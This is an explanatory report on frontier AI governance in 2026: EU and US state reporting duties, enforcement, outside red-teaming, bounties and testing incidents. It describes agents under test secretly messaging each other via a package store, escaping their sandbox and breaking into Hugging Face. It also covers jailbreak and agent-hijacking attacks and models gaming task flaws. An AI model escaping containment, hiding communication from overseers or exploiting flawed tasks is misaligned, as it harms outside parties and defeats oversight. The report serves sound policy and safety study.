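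The Code also affects who reports to whom. It distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing the risk process, managing the risks, monitoring that management, and assuring the board that it works. A company can satisfy the Code by giving oversight to a board committee and risk management to executives such as the head of research. The executive who does the monitoring must not also run research or product development. OpenAI reportedly put one executive in charge of both research and safety in July 2026. If so, it would need another executive at that level to do the monitoring, or would have to convince the AI Office that its arrangement is adequate.

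The requirement for outside testing does the most for independence. Both the lab's own staff and qualified external evaluators must test the model, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and must have no known differences that would materially raise it. Claude Haiku 5.5, for which Anthropic ran only automated biology tests, looks like the kind of small model this exception is meant for.

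The other exception applies when a lab searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't appoint any. The lab may then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The manager who arranges outside assessments has to start the search well before launch, since a late search would not meet the condition.

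The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the lab. A firm that earned most of its income from one lab would struggle to meet that definition. Labs must also give evaluators enough time and adequate access, including to a helpful-only model where appropriate. In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR had ten for its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, though that work had a narrow purpose and may not have been Anthropic's only outside evaluation under the Code.

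The tightest deadlines are for reporting serious incidents. A lab must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The lab must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report doesn't need a full analysis of the cause, so staff can't delay it until engineers finish one.

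### California and other states

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, calls it the first American law to regulate frontier developers.

Large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and discloses the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A lab that used no third-party evaluators could meet this disclosure requirement by saying so, but under the European Code it could go without them only by using one of the exceptions.

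Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents defined as critical involve death, injury or catastrophe, but the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A hacking incident in which nobody was hurt might not qualify.

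The Act protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes many preparedness and red-team employees. A lab may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. Outside red teamers on short contracts might not be protected, because they might not count as employees.

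In 2026 California added two laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. A programme manager who hires outside assessors will need a lawyer's help to determine whether an engagement counts as an audit and, if so, what legal consequences follow. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's Act but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

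The last column of the table is a guide to where the work would naturally fall, since the laws seldom name a department.

| Instrument | Duty | Date | Function in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice | Framework and Model Report | Enforceable since August 2026 | Threat modelling, evaluations, legal |
| EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice | Independent external evaluation | Enforceable since August 2026 | Liaison with outside assessors |
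| EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice | First incident report in 2 to 15 days | Enforceable since August 2026 | Incident response, security, legal |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework and transparency reports | January 2026 | Risk assessment, policy, legal |
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports and whistleblower channel | January 2026 | Incident response, compliance |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules on auditors | Passed in 2026 | Liaison with outside assessors, legal |
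| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety rules, incident reports in 72 hours | January 2027 | Policy, incident response, legal |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audit | 2028 | Compliance, with records from every team |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 | Executives, board |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Audits, model cards and incident reports | Proposed 23 July 2026 | None yet |

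Suppose a lab starts selling a model in the EU on 1 March 2027. It must have finalized its framework by 15 February. The Model Report is due on the day of launch, although the AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. On 10 May, staff discover that the model has broken into another company's systems. The first European report is due by 15 May. If the event met the states' definitions, New York's deadline would be 13 May and California's would be 25 May. Staff on duty must get legal answers about all three reports while engineers are still working out what happened.

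### OpenAI's single document

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the framework that California law requires the company to publish. The report known in Europe as a Safety and Security Model Report is called a transparency report in California. Writing one framework for both places is sensible, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, also draws on both sets of rules.

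OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California Act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for European purposes, so they rely on evidence from researchers who test models in San Francisco. The directors need enough information to question that evidence, but OpenAI doesn't describe how they get this information.

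OpenAI may run lighter tests of a model between full assessments, for example when it releases an updated version. These tests are in addition to the six-monthly check on Model Reports and the yearly assessment of the framework.

OpenAI's six-month rule is slightly looser than the Code's. Under the Code, a lab can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (which include the tools it can use) have not changed. OpenAI's exception requires only that capabilities have not "materially" changed. A model that had become no more capable but more inclined to leave its test environment could therefore need an update under the Code but not under OpenAI's six-month rule. OpenAI separately promises an update when changes in use or a serious incident undermine its safety justification, so the difference may be small in practice.

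OpenAI's incident response plan covers more events than the law requires it to report. Staff assess an event's severity, then investigate, and then determine whether the company must notify an authority. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, employees, regulators and the press among its sources of alerts.

### Voluntary agreements

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) calls the agreement nonbinding. A lab that never appointed the auditor would break its commitment to the president, but a court couldn't order it to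 comply based on the Accord alone.

A voluntary promise can still acquire legal force. The California Act requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a commitment that goes beyond the statute could become enforceable once a lab includes it in its framework. A company that tells customers it tests its models under strict controls may also face a claim that it deceived them, as OpenAI now does. Policy staff who draft such statements therefore have a practical reason to ask the testers whether the statements are true.

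### Enforcement up to December 2026

Before August 2026, the European Commission depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement.

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn in extreme cases, and it is building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology publisher Heise for both points.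 To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set concerned security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The other, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. The office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. Lab staff who manage outside testing would have to supply much of the answer to the first set.

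In November, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about test incidents. She told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of events from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* adds that it also asked how the companies had changed their practices.

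On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

It is unsettled whether the Act covers accidents during testing. Constantin (2026) noted in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act exempts some research activity, and a lab could argue that running an unreleased model in a test environment is research. Bloomberg's sources suggested the counterargument that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lab's argument succeeded, much of the work that caused the 2026 incidents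 would fall outside the regulator's authority.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. An FTC official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in and other incidents. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about how safe its practices were. The state says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

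The claims rest on consumer protection and public nuisance law, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The reports of the suit don't mention SB 53, perhaps because the break-in didn't fit its definition of a critical incident or because the older laws offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models and to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. A judge who granted the first request would directly set rules for the testing teams.

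OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, an independent report it commissioned, and stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. Similar accidents at other labs may show that the problem is hard, but they don't answer the claim that OpenAI described its controls inaccurately.

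Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced a broader proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. It would require transparency, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors want uniform national standards to replace differing state laws, so the bill could change or replace some of the duties in the table.

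Under the bill, an independent organisation would have to determine that a company's safety protocols keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The government would license competing auditors and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to press companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Licensing would give auditors a reason to be careful, but lenient auditors may still win more business if labs choose and pay them. In mid-November, lawmakers were still debating proposals for mandatory audits.

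### More independence, or more paperwork?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supports the view that the laws have mainly produced paperwork. OpenAI describes it as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" and doesn't promise in it to consult outside experts, although the Code requires independent evaluation unless an exception applies. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, so it provides little guidance on experimental models in training and testing, the stage at which the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

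Regulators received incident reports, which they couldn't count on before the law, but Virkkunen's complaint suggests that the reports didn't adequately explain what had happened. She also thought that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A reporting deadline that starts when a lab becomes aware of an incident does little about incidents that nobody at the lab has noticed.

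The demands regulators can now make are better evidence of independence. The AI Office asked the leading developers how they use external evaluators, and a lab that has none must justify that in its Model Report. The Code also requires labs to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A lab may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and, except in unusual cases, may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These rules limit the company's control, although there is little public evidence yet that the AI Office has enforced them.

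The paperwork is also useful in itself. Investigators can compare a dated justification that lists the conditions under which it would fail with later events, and a lab will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem. The record may also protect a tester who warned that monitoring was inadequate. But a lab that expects its files to end up in court may encourage staff to write less down. Companies can also still withhold a lot, as Bonta complained OpenAI did when it answered his subpoenas with redacted documents and blog posts.

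So far, the laws have added more documentation than independent judgement. Regulators now have the right to question a lab, but the lab's own staff still produce most of the evidence in its answers. The Illinois audits should change that somewhat from 2028, because an outsider will have to examine the lab every year, even if nothing has gone wrong.

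## How does outside red-team and security testing work, and how do its findings reach decisions?

Until the Illinois audits begin, outsiders test frontier models mainly under contracts the labs write, in bounty programmes the labs run, or through voluntary agreements between labs and government institutes. The labs therefore have a large say in what testers may attack, which version of the model they get and what happens to their findings.

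Besides outside red teaming and expert probing, OpenAI uses independent evaluations and methodology reviews. In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation applies its own methods to measure an ability such as hacking. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how the lab ran its own tests.

### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose the lab in the pathogen case now pays outsiders to attack the classifier it built to stop novices from getting dangerous help. Ahmad and colleagues describe the choices OpenAI makes in this kind of testing, and the labs' job postings suggest who would handle each step.

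A preparedness researcher sets the question. Lab staff generally choose the initial topics because they have seen the early test results. Ahmad and colleagues say each topic should ideally come with a hypothesis about who could harm whom, and how. In this case, the hypothesis might be that a novice can get a complete set of instructions past the classifier. Testers can then correct the question. For example, a virologist might point out that the novice would need help with a step the researcher had considered harmless.

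The manager who handles outside assessments finds the testers. The lab needs people who are good at bypassing classifiers, and biologists who can tell whether the extracted answers are correct. Few people can do both, and qualified biologists become harder to find as models improve, because judging the answers takes more expertise.

Lawyers draw up the contract. Testers must agree to keep the details of successful attacks secret because they are dangerous. Testers also see an unreleased model before their competitors do, which could give them an unfair head start in research or business.

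Engineers then prepare the model. Ahmad and colleagues compare four versions that testers might receive.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without safeguards | What the model can do by itself, including abilities nobody expected | Results may be out of date by launch |
| Unreleased, with some safeguards | Whether the model's own refusals hold | Differs from the product customers will use |
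| Unreleased, with model and system safeguards | Whether the classifiers hold as well | May lack the monitoring and enforcement that customers face |
| Released product | Whether the whole system holds | Users already have access to any flaw |

The lab in the example would choose the third version, even though the testers then couldn't find out whether its staff would notice and ban a suspicious account.

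Testers record each prompt and answer, the kind of harm involved, and how serious they consider it and why. The work can be distressing, since they have to think like attackers and read harmful material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support.

A model policy manager triages the findings by comparing them with the lab's rules, but sometimes no rule covers a finding. For example, red teamers testing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it occasionally imitated the user's voice when replying. OpenAI then built safeguards and tests to detect any departure from the approved voices. Testers who could report only breaches of existing rules might never have mentioned the imitation.

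Safeguards engineers make the repairs. When testers found a group of requests that got past the block on sexual images in DALL-E, OpenAI strengthened the block before releasing the system. The lab can also turn the testers' attacks into an automated evaluation. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write new prompts based on the ones its red teamers had used. Such a test is easy to repeat, but it mainly shows that the lab has blocked attacks it already knew about. In the example, the lab would also need to have people attack the repaired classifier.

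A preparedness researcher puts the results into the Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group, and staff summarise them in the system card. The testers depend on the lab's employees to report the findings accurately.

### What testers may publish

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Under these terms, assessors may use their results for research and academic publication if the use isn't commercial, they reveal no confidential information, and OpenAI has approved the text in writing. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work, the terms of the contract and anything an unreleased model produced.

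The definition of an unreleased model covers "versions and snapshots", so results from a helpful-only version could stay confidential long after the ordinary version goes on sale. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years for most information but continues for trade secrets.

OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check facts, but the published clause doesn't limit its reasons for refusing approval.

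OpenAI has used this power on METR's reports. Its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. In a public comment, Lucas Sato listed the redactions from METR's earlier report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public document that wasn't meant as formal oversight.

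That is reassuring about the GPT-5 report, though OpenAI had no strong reason to object, because METR had concluded that both models posed little risk of the kinds it examined. The clause would matter more if an assessor wanted to publish an alarming result a week before a launch.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please OpenAI, but assessors may still want to please it so that they are hired again.

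### How OpenAI handled 22 recommendations

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Classifiers and account bans can't prevent misuse of such a model, because users run it on their own computers and can retrain it. So OpenAI staff trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see whether it would reach "High", the lower of the two levels in the Preparedness Framework.

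Few organisations outside the big labs could repeat that experiment. OpenAI instead asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers received a draft paper, details of the training data and results from an earlier trial on another model, and had an hour to question the paper's authors.

OpenAI set narrow limits on what outside reviewers could recommend. METR (2025) reports that a suggestion had to concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed suggestions about safeguards. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

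The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three of the four biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result could plausibly determine whether a model counted as High. OpenAI added training data containing procedures with deliberate errors, and built a similar test from procedures that weren't available online.

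OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting the three other urgent recommendations, so readers can judge them for themselves. One reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a safety signal it couldn't get elsewhere. Another recommendation was to let the model attempt every task several times and keep the best result, which OpenAI had already tried in part and expected to add little. The third was to compare refusals with closed models, which OpenAI thought would be uninformative.

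OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight. They probably differ over METR's urgent request for clear criteria for calling a model High, which METR considers only partly met. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. METR's original post mentioned differences between the draft and final papers on this subject, but METR removed the passage because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. This was OpenAI's only material edit, and it concerned the point on which METR was least satisfied, though METR says the removal didn't change its conclusions.

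OpenAI explained what happened next more clearly than it did for GPT-6 Astra a year later. METR's recommendations went to the company's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. After reviewing the tests, the group concluded that even the retrained model had not reached the High capability threshold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) states that the results contributed to the decision to release the open-weight model.

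So the reviewers influenced the decision by improving the evidence, but they had no say in how much danger was too much. Without the thresholds, nobody outside OpenAI can check that judgment.

### Paying people who find a way through

Unlike assessors, participants in a bounty programme earn money only if they break something. Labs use bounties mostly to look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Labs worry more about these than about a single bad answer, because a novice working on a long project would need reliable help many times.

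*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic recruited people to attack a prototype of its classifiers. About 800 people applied through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Anthropic invited 405, based on their availability, red-teaming experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment". The invitees included professors, professional red teamers and newcomers. An estimated 183 of them became active.

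Participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Nobody got all ten, even though an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Anthropic paid $95,000, including small payments for survey answers, for an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

Sharma and colleagues' result has two weaknesses. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it in that form. Many of the better scores came from attacks that exploited the grading scheme with long or innocuous answers, which earned points without giving much dangerous help.

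Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, challenging participants to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

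The week-long demonstration showed that thousands of hours without a success were weak evidence that no universal jailbreak existed. It is not enough to conclude that an open crowd is better at finding jailbreaks than an invited one, because the demonstration graded each attempt automatically, so participants knew at once whether they were getting closer, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. A real attacker would have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out whether they worked.

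Since then both companies have made such programmes permanent. A later Anthropic bounty covered classifiers the company had not yet deployed. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants get free access to a copy of the protections on its most advanced model and can earn up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who could answer five biology questions with a single prompt. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000, without explaining the increase. The larger reward could mean that successful attacks have become harder to find, or that the company has become more worried about them.

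Both companies require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's participants may say they took part but may not describe a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

### The older rules of computer security

Companies let outsiders test the security of their systems long before language models existed. They hire penetration testers to attack agreed systems within an agreed time, and they publish disclosure policies that tell everyone else how to report a flaw. Because looking for flaws without permission can be a crime, many policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules.

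In an April 2023 version of its disclosure policy, OpenAI promised to treat good-faith research as authorised under the main US anti-hacking law and to waive any terms of use that would forbid it. Researchers had to stop if they reached other people's data or model weights. They also had to keep any flaw they found secret until OpenAI authorised disclosure, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Anthropic's rules of May 2026 contain a similar safe harbour, though Anthropic alone judges whether someone acted in good faith.

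A software flaw usually has a definite repair. Once the company has made it, publishing the details helps others avoid the same mistake. Anthropic's security rules therefore support researchers' right to publish and ask them to coordinate the timing. Its jailbreak programme doesn't presume a right to publish, because a jailbreak that fails today may work again after a small change or on another company's model. This stricter rule also prevents outsiders from learning how often a lab's safeguards have failed.

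People who look for jailbreaks without an invitation also have less legal certainty. Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, although it gives an email address for reporting them, so it is unclear whether the safe harbour would protect someone who looked for one. A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, so it would be little help to a tester who ended up inside another company's systems, as the labs' own models did in 2026.

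Red-team and security testing overlap more than the separate programmes suggest. In Anthropic's first classifier bounty, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Staff then discovered that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a software error had let some of it through, so a user would still have received it.

OpenAI's security bounty has rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. In March 2026, OpenAI added a public safety bounty for problems such as a web page whose text takes control of a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify, such an attack must work at least half the time. The security and safety bounty teams triage the reports and can pass them to each other. The public programme still excludes jailbreaks.

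### Government institutes

The best documented example of a combined attack comes from CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave CAISI's specialists early access to ChatGPT Agent so they could learn how it was built. They later tested the released version.

CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI says CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless because other protections stood in the way, while CyberScoop attributes that view to OpenAI's engineers.

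CAISI's team then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which planted text changes what an AI agent does, and the combination worked about half the time. The team had experience in conventional penetration testing, without which it might never have found the flaws, and in jailbreaking, without which it might have stopped when they were blocked. It also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search.

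OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. That speed suggests that the finding went straight to engineers who could act on it, without waiting for a committee. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI retried the attack after the fix. CAISI was testing the released product, so customers were presumably exposed until OpenAI fixed it.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did longer work on biological misuse, which began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI says such work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

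OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans, which would have kept interrupting the testers. The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again.

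The institute reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed some in the product's software, some by changing how it enforced its rules, and others by retraining classifiers. Some of the most useful findings came from testing the whole product, which revealed settings that let harmful material in or out unchecked. According to OpenAI, by the end a universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many alarms that an ordinary user attempting it would probably have lost their account.

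This is the best evidence that outside testing can change a product, because the same people also tested the fixes. But it comes from OpenAI's own account. The agreements are voluntary and don't give either institute the power to delay a release.

### Narrow, short and steered by the lab

Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teaming focuses on the model and neglects the people and systems around it. They add that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if a company doesn't track the findings, fix the problems and check the fixes.

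The work with the two government institutes partly answers this, since their teams examined whole products and OpenAI fixed what they found. But the programmes open to most outsiders are still narrow. Anthropic's security bounty excludes attacks that involve deceiving employees, bribing an insider or walking into a building. Forbidding strangers from trying these is sensible, but someone determined to steal a model's weights would consider all of them, so a lab has to hire a specialist team to test them.

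Outside tests can also be very short. For ChatGPT Agent, two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours in total on manual red teaming. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. During part of SecureBio's work, the product apparently changed and began answering after a single brief step of reasoning, which lowered its scores on two sets of questions.

The experts thought the model could save trained researchers days of work, but that it made errors that could set a less experienced person back by months. OpenAI decided to treat the product as High in biology as a precaution. Its stated reason was gradual improvement over earlier models that were already close to the threshold, so it is hard to tell how much the outside experts' opinions influenced the decision.

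OpenAI can also point to more than 5,000 hours of testing of its biology safeguards, in three campaigns, and to bounties that now run all year. But total hours can mislead. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test in which AISI raised the models' token budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of words). Performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the end, so a score from a small budget is only a lower bound.

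The complaint that labs steer outside testers' work is the hardest to answer. OpenAI chose the scope of the gpt-oss review and approved METR's text. This arrangement can be defended, though, because confidentiality agreements let a lab share information it would otherwise keep secret, and a narrow request can produce advice that engineers have time to use. METR's urgent recommendations were specific, and OpenAI acted on nearly all of them.

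In the playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports, which version of the model they tested, how much effort they spent and how they checked for misleading results. One of its examples is METR's test of GPT-5.4. At first, the model appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks, and the estimate fell to about six hours. Another example is a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The model did not underperform on purpose, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested.

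Reports written this way would make a lab's influence easier to spot, though they wouldn't remove it. A reader could see that a reassuring result came from a small budget or a weakened version. OpenAI doesn't say in the playbook who should choose the question or whether an evaluator may publish over a lab's objection. It asks evaluators who measure abilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding tool. That probably gives a truer picture of what customers can do, but it makes outsiders rely on the company's software.

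Some findings have no obvious route to a decision. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat. Its main criticism was that the product relied heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure. An engineer can repair a vulnerability in a day, but a criticism of the whole design has to reach someone who can change it. OpenAI still relied on monitoring as one of its main safeguards when it released GPT-6 Astra a year later.

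In OpenAI's own account of red teaming, Ahmad and colleagues concluded that the practice needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways of holding someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. The gpt-oss reviewers had neither. They could improve the tests, but OpenAI set the thresholds and decided which of their recommendations to follow.

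## What did the testing incidents of 2026 show about who is responsible for a test?

Testers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it something to attack, often in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers usually switch off the model's safeguards when measuring ability, so the exercise is safe only if the model can't reach anything outside the simulation.

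In 2026, models under test attacked or misused real systems in at least five cases. In four of them, the test environment belonged to an organisation other than the lab that trained the model. When the work is divided this way, each party can assume that another has checked the connection to the internet.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most serious breach came from one of OpenAI's own tests. In July the company was running several models on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. One was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Each agent (a copy of a model working on one task) should have worked alone and offline. But the agents could install software through a shared package store, and they used it to leave each other messages. They then exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet.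 Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

No contractor shared responsibility for OpenAI's incident, but several of its own teams had seen parts of the problem. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), one team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

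On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the store, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used. The leaders of the response did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by the next day.

The security staff closed the hole and changed the credentials, as they normally would after an intrusion. Those steps would have been enough if the intruder had been a person who then left. But the models' own behaviour was the cause, and OpenAI restarted the same kind of test without addressing it. Someone who understood how the models had been behaving in training might have objected if they had been part of the response.

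OpenAI did not discover the break-in at Hugging Face by watching the test either. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's staff found credentials linking the two events only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

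The design of the test also contributed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with a solvable task had less reason to look for a way out, so the people who choose and maintain a test share some responsibility for what models do during it.

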